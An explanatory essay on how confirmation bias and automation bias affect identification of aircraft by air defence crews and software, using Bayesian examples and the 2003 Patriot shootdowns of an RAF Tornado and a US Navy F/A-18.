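# Confirmation bias and presumed identity in automated military threat classification

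## How air defence units decide what an aircraft is

Before air defence crews fire, they have to work out what each object on the radar is and who is flying it, often within minutes and from evidence that fits more than one answer. Crews and their computers therefore start with a presumed identity, a working label such as "unknown" or "assumed friend", which they keep until better evidence replaces it. Air defence posts couldn't operate without these labels, but an expectation can also bias how crews interpret the evidence that should correct it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Missing a real threat and mistaking a harmless aircraft for one are both dangerous. In 1987 an Iraqi jet struck the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had failed to identify the threat. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how, in 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook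 an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

### From radar echo to track

Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield in an unfriendly country and climbs over the sea towards a warship. The ship's radar picks up a series of echoes as the aircraft moves, and the software joins them into a track, which is a record with a number, position, course and speed. The software can join echoes incorrectly and give one aircraft more than one track number. In *Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 summary of US Navy research, Liebhaber and Feher proposed showing each track's earlier numbers on the screen, which experienced officers had asked for.

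The crew must now answer several questions that are easily confused. Classification means deciding what kind of object they have detected, such as an airliner, a fighter or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whose it is. Threat assessment means judging what its operators intend and what it could do. One answer doesn't always determine the next, since a fighter may belong to an ally and an enemy transport plane may be taking freight home. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) lists the questions in the order a missile crew meets them: what is it, whose is it, is it hostile, and do we engage? Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked on the US Army's Patriot missile system, on and off, since the late 1970s. Classifying an object as a ballistic missile nearly answers the other questions, because it can't be a civilian flight, but classifying it as an aircraft leaves them much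 more open.

### Asking the aircraft: IFF

The ship next sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Modes 1 and 2 carry military codes for the type of mission and the particular unit or aircraft. Mode 3, which civil controllers call Mode A, carries the four-digit number that air traffic control gives to both airliners and military aircraft. Mode C adds altitude, and the newer civil Mode S gives each airframe its own address. An enemy can imitate all of these because none depends on a secret. In Mode 4, only a transponder that holds the current cryptographic key can give a valid reply. According to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual that four US services share, Mode 4 was then the primary means of identifying friendly platforms. Mode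 5, which has stronger encryption, has since been replacing it.

Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) can identify only friends. A valid encrypted (Mode 4) reply is very strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the key to produce it. Getting no valid reply is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because airliners don't give one either, nor do friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an out-of-date key.

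When an aircraft does not reply to IFF, the crew's interpretation therefore depends largely on presumption. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual in which the Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might well be at fault and advised them to get as many air units as possible onto the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Commanders can also change the presumption. The ALSA Center manual's options for when Mode 4 stops working normally include new rules of engagement, heavier reliance on data links between units, redrawn weapon zones and a revised identification matrix, the table used to turn evidence into a label. Revising the matrix can change the identity assigned to an aircraft even when its behaviour is the same.

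The crew also compares the track with civil flight plans, published air routes and the airspace control order, which sets out corridors for friendly aircraft. A match supports a civil or friendly identity but does not prove it, because an attacker can also follow an air route. NATO uses the term "zombie" for a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern.

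### The identity label

After these checks, the unit labels the aircraft with a standard identity. NATO (2005) defined these identities in an agreement called STANAG 1241 so that allied units could exchange tactical information in the same terms. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) reproduces the definitions, which are shortened below.

| Label | Meaning | Is it a presumption? |
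|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | No identity yet; NATO treats it as a status |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track without identifying it | Makes no claim, though rules may attach one |
| Assumed friend | Assumed to be a friend from its characteristics, behaviour or origin | Yes |
| Friend | Belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group | Not about the track, though possibly about the nation |
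| Neutral | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | A conclusion from indications |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | Yes |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | A conclusion from indications |

"Assumed friend" and "suspect" are presumptions by definition. "Pending" and "unknown" formally presume nothing, but a track has to carry some label while the crew waits for evidence, and a local rule may require the crew to treat unknowns as enemies. Nationality can make a track suspect, but it is not among the grounds for calling one hostile. "Hostile" is as much a threat assessment as an identity, since its definition depends on danger to friendly forces and does not mention ownership. Under the same definition,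 a hostile label does not necessarily imply clearance to engage.

On screen, a presumed identity looks much like an established one. NATO (2011) prescribed a dotted frame for assumed friend, suspect and pending, to mark the identity as uncertain, and a solid frame for the other labels. But in the American standard an assumed friend has the same cyan as a friend, and a suspect has the same red as a hostile. An operator who scans a crowded display by colour therefore has to check the frame to tell a suspect from a hostile. Newer editions have replaced these documents (NATO (2023) is the current symbology), so details of the wording and symbols may have changed.

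### The cues and how much they are worth

If our aircraft has given no valid IFF reply and is labelled "unknown", the crew still has to judge what it is about to do. Participants in the Navy studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarise had an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence posts on ships with the Aegis combat system. The researchers identified 18 cues for assessing an aircraft, and each participant typically used between 6 and 13 of them. The six most influential cues were, in order, origin, IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an air route, and radar emissions.

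Those weights come from how often and how early people consulted each cue, so they measure habit. The studies did not measure how diagnostic each cue is, meaning how much more often hostile aircraft show it than other aircraft do. For most cues, one has to infer this from how aircraft fly.

Origin should rank first among the cues when someone has watched the aircraft take off. *Who Goes There*, a report on friendly fire by the US Office of Technology Assessment, gives the convincing example of a fighter that long-range surveillance tracks from an enemy airfield. Origin is much weaker evidence if airliners use the same runway, and it is no help if the radar first picks up the aircraft in mid-flight.

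Emissions are good evidence of an aircraft's type, because a fighter's radar has a recognisable signature. Units can use them to classify an aircraft, but not to identify it as friendly or hostile when both sides fly the same model. An aircraft with its radar switched off emits no such signature.

Altitude, speed and heading are weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity than they seem. Airliners cruise high but pass through every lower altitude as they climb and descend. An attacker flies towards the ship, but so does an airliner whose route crosses it. On a threat scale from 1 to 7, the Navy participants added 0.2 for an aircraft flying at 250 knots near a coast and 1.8 for one flying at 500, although 500 knots over the ground is an ordinary cruising speed for a passenger jet. Supersonic flight would rule out an airliner, but a fighter doesn't need to fly that fast and usually doesn't.

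Failure to answer radio calls may be the weakest of these cues. A civil pilot may be listening on another frequency, or may hear a warning to an "unidentified aircraft" and not realise it is meant for them. A reply isn't much better evidence, since a hostile pilot can lie. Radio response does not appear in the list of cues appended to Liebhaber and Feher's paper, although crews commonly issue warnings by radio before they fire.

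Intelligence reports, third in order of use, can describe the general situation rather than a particular aircraft. A warning of an attack this weekend, for example, contains no information about the aircraft being identified, but it makes operators more suspicious of every track. It is reasonable to take such a warning into account if the report is sound, but one of the cues operators rely on most can therefore be an expectation rather than an observation.

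Participants began with a guess at the type of aircraft rather than simply adding up the cues. The guess determined which cues they looked at and what values they expected, a set that Liebhaber and Feher call a template. A track that fitted its template got a lower threat rating. The researchers found no sign that anyone switched templates when the data conflicted. Participants fitted the conflicting data into the template they already had, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for it. The team then built an algorithm along the same lines. Its threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced operators, which is decent evidence that the program resembles the operators but doesn't show that the ratings were correct.

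### Who does what in Patriot and Aegis

Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, can each go from detection to launch without human input. The crew chooses how much of that process to automate through the system's settings. In Aegis, these settings are rules called "doctrines", which the crew activates singly or together. The comparison below follows Kahn and colleagues, with details on Patriot from Hawley.

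| Step | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Automatic | Automatic; a drop-track doctrine can remove tracks that meet preset criteria for clutter |
| IFF query | Feeds both manual and automatic identification | An IFF doctrine can send queries automatically within a set area |
| Identity label | Operator, or software in automatic identification mode | Operator, or software under an identification doctrine |
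| Picking out threats | Software identifies and ranks them | Software identifies them and notifies the crew (Auto SM doctrine) |
| Decision to fire | Operator in semi-automatic mode; software in automatic mode unless the operator halts it | Crew, or software under Auto-Special doctrine unless the crew halts it |

The last row matters most because the choice of mode reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a Patriot crew hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, giving an operator few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

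The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are very similar on paper, but the services used them differently. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance ruled out the automatic mode because Hawley's early studies had found it too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against conventional air threats. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, on the argument that ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step. The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The person at the console may also lack the authority to fire. After Patriot units shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force took over engagement authority for Patriot, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still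 held it.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence so that it favours what one already believes more than is warranted. For example, an operator who expects an attack may interpret an ambiguous altitude reading as a dive, and one who expects an airliner may explain away a fighter's radar signal.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows an incorrect instruction from the machine.

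Automation bias and confirmation bias differ in where the favoured answer comes from. Suppose the unknown aircraft is an airliner and the operator wrongly calls it hostile. If the operator relied on the software's red symbol but would have judged correctly from the raw data, the error is automation bias. If the cause was a morning briefing about an expected attack, the error could have happened with no computer in the room. The two biases can also favour opposite answers. Kahn and colleagues report that the Vincennes's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported it descending, and that more trust in the system would have helped.

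Automation bias and confirmation bias are hardest to separate when the software assigns the first label. The operator then holds a belief that came from a machine, but may interpret later evidence to support it as if the belief were their own. Both biases can help a wrong "suspect" label survive, and it is impossible to tell from the final decision alone how much each contributed.

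## When a reasonable expectation becomes a bias

A crew that expects an attack and therefore suspects an unidentified aircraft isn't necessarily biased. Evidence about identity is rarely conclusive, so what the crew should conclude from it depends partly on what they already had good reason to believe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising beliefs, determines how much weight that prior belief should get. Judgements are biased if they depart from the rule in a consistent direction.

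### Bayes' rule and a silent aircraft

The rule is simplest when it is written in odds, meaning the probability that an aircraft is hostile divided by the probability that it isn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the aircraft is hostile before a new piece of evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile as it is if the aircraft is not.

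The numbers in this example are invented. A warship patrols an area without civil traffic, so every aircraft is either hostile or friendly military. The ship sends an encrypted IFF query to an aircraft and gets no valid reply. Suppose this happens with 98% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones. In the other 2% of hostile cases, the system attaches a nearby friendly aircraft's reply to the hostile aircraft's track. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.05, or 19.6.

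If only 2% of aircraft in the area are hostile, the prior odds are about 0.02. Multiplying by 19.6 gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of 29%. Among 1,000 aircraft, nearly all 20 hostile ones would stay silent, but so would 49 of the 980 friendly ones, so most silent aircraft would be friendly. If half of all aircraft are hostile, the same silence raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Two crews with different priors could therefore reach very different probabilities from the same silence without either making a mistake.

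Now suppose the IFF equipment is unreliable and half of all friendly aircraft fail to reply. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.96.

| Probability of hostile before the query | After no reply, IFF working well | After no reply, IFF unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% |

If airliners also used the area, silence would be weaker evidence still.

### An outdated prior

Suppose the crew assumes a 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile because a morning briefing predicted a raid, but the raid is over and the true share of hostile aircraft is back to 2%. With working IFF, they conclude that an aircraft that doesn't reply is 95% likely to be hostile, when the right figure is 29%. Their odds will stay 49 times too high whatever they observe next, although enough good evidence can outweigh the error. If each new cue is five times more probable for a friend than for an enemy,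 two or three independent cues are enough, but a crew with a few minutes may not get that many.

This mistake is serious, but it isn't confirmation bias, because the crew gives the silence its proper weight. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022) likewise defines the bias as unduly discounting observations that contradict a prior belief, so the error is in the likelihood, not the prior. The remedy for an outdated prior is better information about who is flying, and training officers to reason more carefully wouldn't help.

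### Counting the prior twice

After unreliable IFF, the crew puts the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 66%. The altitude reading now flickers, which could mean the start of a dive or just noise. If such flickers are equally common with hostile and friendly aircraft, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 66%.

An officer who thinks the aircraft is probably hostile may interpret the flicker as a dive. That is a defensible guess about altitude, but it is an error to then treat the "dive" as new evidence of hostility. If the officer gives it a likelihood ratio of, say, 3, the odds rise from 1.96 to 5.88 and the probability to 85%. Treating a second flicker the same way raises the probability to 95%, as high as if the IFF had been working properly, even though the officer has learned nothing since the aircraft failed to reply.

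Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, call this "hypothesis-based filtering" and give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably give a strong student the benefit of the doubt, but would be wrong to then count the higher mark as further evidence that the student is strong.

This can happen even when an officer has no wish for the aircraft to be hostile. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, describes the bias as usually unwitting and reports it even among people with no stake in the answer.

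### Searching selectively

Confirmation bias can also affect which evidence people collect. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) found that people tend to test an idea by examining cases where they expect it to hold, which they named the positive test strategy. For example, an officer who thinks that silent aircraft off the usual routes are hostile will mostly investigate such aircraft.

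Checking the aircraft that the officer's rule marks as hostile is often a good way to find mistakes, even though it looks like a bias. Suppose the rule marks 20 of 1,000 aircraft, 20 really are hostile, and the two groups share 12 aircraft. Eight of the marked aircraft are then false alarms, so each check of a marked aircraft has a 40% chance of exposing an error. The eight missed attackers are among the 980 unmarked aircraft, so each check there has only a 0.8% chance. Klayman and Ha show that this advantage holds in general when what the rule is meant to identify is rare and the rule picks out about the right number of cases. But checking marked aircraft reveals only false alarms, so an officer who worries more about missed attackers has a reason to check the unmarked ones despite the poor odds.

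The trouble starts when people test an expectation with a question whose answer would be much the same if the expectation were wrong. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer similarly. An air defence officer might ask whether an aircraft is flying towards the ship. If 90% of hostile aircraft do so, but so do 80% of friendly aircraft returning home, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. A "yes" should then raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 66% to 69%.

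An officer who thinks only about the 90% will find the answer much more convincing than that. Nickerson points out that considering a single hypothesis amounts to ignoring the likelihood ratio, and he cites several studies in which people did so. The same habit would hide the effect of faulty IFF, because deteriorating equipment changes how likely a friendly aircraft is to stay silent but not how likely a hostile one is.

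A comparison with the schedule of returning friendly flights might be far more useful. Suppose 60% of friends match the schedule and 5% of enemies do so by chance. A match would cut the probability that the aircraft is an enemy from 66% to 14%, and a mismatch would raise it to 82%. An officer who skips this check is less well informed, but isn't biased as long as they realise how little they learned from the heading. Rabin and Schrag agree in principle, though they think people generally don't realise how little they learn from such easy questions.

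### How a wrong belief can survive more evidence

The economists Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model to find out when further evidence eventually corrects a misreading. In air defence terms, an aircraft is either hostile or friendly, and an officer begins undecided. The officer then receives a series of independent signals, each correct with probability *a*, which lies between 0.5 (worthless) and 1 (perfect). Once the officer leans towards one identity, they misread each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. They read supporting signals correctly, are unaware of their misreadings and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

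Suppose the aircraft is friendly but the officer leans towards hostile. With probability 1 − *a*, the next signal wrongly supports "hostile" and the officer accepts it. With probability *a*, it supports "friendly", but the officer misreads a share *q* of those signals. The chance that the next reading strengthens the wrong belief is therefore:

(1 − *a*) + *qa*

The wrong belief tends to grow when this is more than one half, which rearranges to:

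*q* > 1 − 1/(2*a*)

Rabin and Schrag prove that officers who misread too many of the signals that contradict what they already believe can end up permanently certain of the wrong identity. If signals are right 90% of the time, officers have to misread more than 44% of the contrary ones for this to happen. At 75% accuracy the threshold is 33%, and at 60% it is only 17%, so a mild bias is most dangerous when the evidence is weak.

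Crossing the threshold doesn't make the error inevitable, because the officer may favor the correct identity from the start or correctly read enough contrary signals to recover. With *q* at 0.5, Rabin and Schrag calculate that the officer ends up certain of the wrong identity 34% of the time at 60% accuracy, 13% at 75% and 2% at 90%. If the officer begins 75% sure of the wrong identity, the 13% figure at 75% accuracy rises to 48%.

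Those results assume an unlimited number of signals, but a crew may get only half a dozen. The table below shows results for an officer who starts out 75% sure that a friendly aircraft is hostile and whose signals are 75% accurate. The six-signal figures come from applying the model's rules one step at a time, and the long-run figures follow Rabin and Schrag.

| Share of contrary signals misread (*q*) | Still leans hostile after six signals | Never recovers |
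|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 48% |

An officer who misreads a quarter of contrary signals is below the threshold and would eventually recover. After six signals, though, the misreading has doubled the officer's chance of still being wrong. For air defence, this short-run effect probably matters more than whether the officer would eventually recover.

The model also implies that a reviewer should sometimes draw a different conclusion from an officer's log than the officer does. Suppose the officer recorded four hostile signals and three friendly ones, each 75% accurate, and is therefore 75% sure that the aircraft is hostile. If the officer misreads 95% of signals that contradict their current view, a reviewer who knows this should put the probability that the aircraft is hostile at only 39%, because some of the "hostile" entries were probably friendly signals,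 whereas the officer tends to record a contrary signal only when there was one. (This case is extreme, and Rabin and Schrag put the chance of such a misleading mixture at little more than half a percent.) By contrast, an officer who has just changed their mind after long resistance probably has better evidence for the new view than they realise.

Rabin and Schrag admit that some of their assumptions are unrealistic. They keep *q* constant, although they'd expect people to misread more as they grow more confident. They also treat signals as independent, but an aircraft's speed and altitude often change together in a single manoeuvre. They choose values of *q* for illustration rather than estimating it from people's behaviour. The model therefore shows that a modest tendency to misread could preserve a wrong identity, but not how often crews have that tendency.

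### How sure a crew must be to fire

Even a perfectly accurate probability doesn't settle whether to shoot, because the two possible errors have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and *M* the cost of letting a hostile one attack. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is the cheaper choice when:

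*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This assumes that the missile would stop the attack, that correct decisions have no downside and that the crew has to choose immediately. If both errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a commander considers a missed attack four times as bad as a mistaken shootdown, the threshold falls to 20%. With the opposite weighting, it rises to 80%.

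In the quiet area, a silent aircraft is 29% likely to be hostile. A crew with a 20% threshold would fire on it while correctly believing that it is probably a friend. If they followed this policy for all 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example, they would shoot down 49 friends to stop about 20 attackers. The crew's estimate is accurate, so they have shown no bias in reading the evidence, but many people would object, with good reason, to how they weigh lives and ships.

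After a shootdown, an investigator can easily mistake a low firing threshold for confirmation bias, because either could lead a crew to fire at a friendly aircraft on thin evidence. It helps to know how likely the crew thought it was that the aircraft was hostile before they decided to fire. Higher stakes should change the threshold but not this estimate. If an officer's estimate jumps from 29% to 70% only because the ship is carrying more people, the stakes have distorted their reading of the evidence.

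Nickerson uses the term more loosely here. He agrees that refusing to eat a mushroom that might be poisonous is sensible, whether or not it is poisonous, but he also says that accepting a hypothesis on weak evidence for practical reasons could count as "a confirmation bias of sorts". That wording does not distinguish acting as if something is true from believing it. A crew can prepare to fire at an aircraft while still recording that it is probably friendly, and anyone who uses their report later will need to know whether they believed the aircraft was hostile or were only acting as if it were.

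Self-defence justifies a low threshold for firing only when the crew has no time to learn more. If they can still check the schedule of returning flights, a match would lower the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 29% to 3%, and a mismatch would raise it to 49%. They would find a match, and hold fire, about 44% of the time. If the check takes thirty seconds and the ship has two minutes, the crew should wait for the result.

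### Whether the bias can be rational

Some researchers argue that much of what looks like confirmation bias is correct reasoning. The dispute is often about an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), which Rabin and Schrag describe. The experimenters gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Each group reported that its original view had become stronger.

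*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that shared evidence brings people closer together on average, but that Bayesian updating can push them further apart over a short period with limited data. On that view, the result of Lord and colleagues "cannot be viewed as irrational". *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) gives a different reason. Examining information takes effort, so a rational person may scrutinise surprising claims more closely than expected ones.

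Distrust of a source can also justify discounting what it reports. Suppose a crew is 95% sure that an aircraft is hostile when a coastal observer reports that it is friendly. The crew thinks there is a 50% chance that the observer is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that the observer is guessing. The probability of a "friendly" report is then 30% if the aircraft is hostile and 70% if it is friendly, so the crew's estimate that the aircraft is hostile should fall to 89%. It would have fallen to 68% if the crew had known that the observer was reliable. The crew should also lower its estimate that the observer is reliable from 50% to 22%. A second crew that started out 95% sure the aircraft was friendly would be reasoning just as soundly if it raised that estimate to 63%.

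However, both crews should give the report the same likelihood ratio for identity, about 0.43. If the first crew uses its new, lower opinion of the observer to discount the same report again, it ends at 93% instead of 89% because it has counted its prior twice. Rabin and Schrag note that Lord and colleagues made a similar distinction about their own experiment. People may reasonably judge a study's quality partly by whether its result seems plausible, but they shouldn't then treat that judgement as more support for what they already thought.

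Distrust can therefore explain why a belief might change too little to satisfy an outsider, but not why someone would become more confident after seeing evidence that is equally probable either way. Nickerson cites experiments from 1969 and 1977 in which people drew coloured beads to work out the mix of colours in a bag. Draws that were equally probable under both possible mixes could still make people more confident in the mix they favoured. Saving effort doesn't explain this either, because a person who ignores a bead should be no more confident than before. In another experiment that Nickerson cites, people sometimes counted evidence against their hypothesis as evidence for it. That could be rational if they thought a source was lying, but not when the evidence is a draw of beads. These results are the best evidence that the bias is real.

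Another test is whether the order of the evidence changes the conclusion, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that people show order effects and that Bayesian models generally don't. In an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme (1967), which Nickerson describes, participants judged which of two urns a series of coloured chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other by the same amount, but participants still thought the first urn more likely.

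This is weaker evidence than the beads, because someone who sensibly stops paying attention after reaching an early answer would also favour what came first. Rabin and Schrag allow for that explanation when they discuss an experiment in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with very blurred pictures eventually identified them, compared with more than half of those who started with slightly blurred ones. An operator who follows an aircraft from its first faint echoes may likewise be less likely to identify it than a colleague who arrives later.

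The two groups in the capital punishment study may already have had different habits of interpretation. Experiments that assign expectations at random avoid this problem. Darley and Gross (1983) led some students to believe that a nine-year-old girl came from a wealthy background and others that she came from a poor one. Students who did not see her answer any questions rated her reading at grade 4.29 if they thought she was wealthy and 3.90 if they thought she was poor. Among students who watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success, the ratings were 4.67 and 3.71, so the gap more than doubled even though both groups saw the same video. This is strong evidence that expectations changed how the students interpreted the video, although some Bayesian models with more than two possibilities can also produce widening disagreement.

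Part of the dispute arises because people use one name for different patterns. *Conservative Updating* (2021) says that confirmation bias arises when people give their prior more weight when news contradicts it than when news supports it. An officer who is equally slow to accept signs of hostility and signs of friendliness is stubborn, but isn't showing this bias. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) finds that confirmatory updating isn't equivalent to the tendency to read conflicting evidence as support.

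It can be rational to discount a doubtful source, to stop searching when attention is scarce and to concentrate on suspicious aircraft, but not to draw confidence from worthless evidence or to count a prior twice. To tell whether a judgement was rational or biased, an investigator needs to know roughly how strong the evidence was. Researchers can control the strength of the evidence in a simulator, but after a real shootdown investigators often have to estimate it from incomplete records.

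## What identification rules and data-fusion software assume

Identification software weighs evidence as an officer does, but people choose the weights before the aircraft appears, sometimes years before. Simple systems store these choices as rules. Data-fusion software, which combines reports from several sensors into one identity, can store them as probabilities, which are easier to inspect than rules but can be just as wrong.

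### Classification by rule

Many combat systems use "if-then" rules that come from military doctrine, according to *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. For example, a hypothetical rule might classify an object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, if the object is fast, descends towards the radar and gives no IFF reply.

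Each condition is useful only if friendly aircraft seldom meet it. The descent condition works badly near a friendly airfield, because every returning aircraft has to descend. The IFF condition depends on working transponders and on the battery having the right codes. Whoever writes the rule is therefore assuming something about which aircraft are in the sky, even though the rule contains no prior probability.

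The conditions can also overlap. Suppose 10% of friendly aircraft meet each of three conditions. If the conditions are independent, one friendly aircraft in 1,000 meets all three. But if the fast aircraft are also the descending ones, as they might be when jets return to base, one in 100 does. The false-hostile rate, the share of friendly or civilian objects that the software classifies as hostile, is then ten times what the designer expected.

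Hammond's main objection is that yes-or-no rules handle uncertain sensor data poorly. If the cut-off is a 20-degree descent, for example, readings of 19 and 21 degrees lead to different classifications even when the radar can't reliably tell them apart. A looser cut-off catches more kinds of missile but also more friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, reports that a US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had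 about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, attributes the breadth to Patriot's worldwide deployment. This battery was already in Kuwait, so it had less need for worldwide criteria than one that the Army might send anywhere.

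The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked its encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to use their procedures for flying without IFF.

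The battery could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board found that the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, though, Mode 1 codes would not have helped.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. McCarthy points out that the battery was relying on Mode 4 alone to identify friends.

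The Board named eight contributory factors without ranking them. Besides those above, they included the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, misleading instructions for flying without IFF, and return routes that planners had drawn without considering where the Patriots were. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more emphasis on the aircraft. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

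### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley recounts that batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected the jet, and its crew decided that the "missile" was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they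 were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered two missiles launched, and the pilot died.

Hawley's later account differs in two important ways. He writes that radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a PAC-3 with its own seeker, detected no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

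Central Command therefore described a misidentified aircraft and an order to launch, whereas Hawley describes a false track and an accidental launch. In a 2007 report, Hawley had earlier called the case a misclassified aircraft. An explanation from Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and weapons analyst, could reconcile much of this. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, which could have created false targets that the system then matched to real aircraft nearby. Postol was not part of the investigation, and Central Command's summary did not explain how the error arose.

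The inquiries also differed in how they treated the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported Central Command's finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but a spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias.

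### Weighing the explanations

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the Iraq war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its only air defence role was to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles. In 30 days it engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The committee put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but most of the traffic over Iraq was friendly aircraft.

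The rate of friendly shootdowns depends heavily on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 0.005%, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. When real missiles are rare, mistakes can make up a large share of engagements even if the error rate per sortie is tiny. The true rate of misclassification may also have been higher, since crews may not have fired on every misclassified track. SpaceNews reports that two days after the Tornado's loss, a battery locked on to a US F-16. The Defense Science Board describes what was probably the same incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in the belief that it was an enemy missile site.

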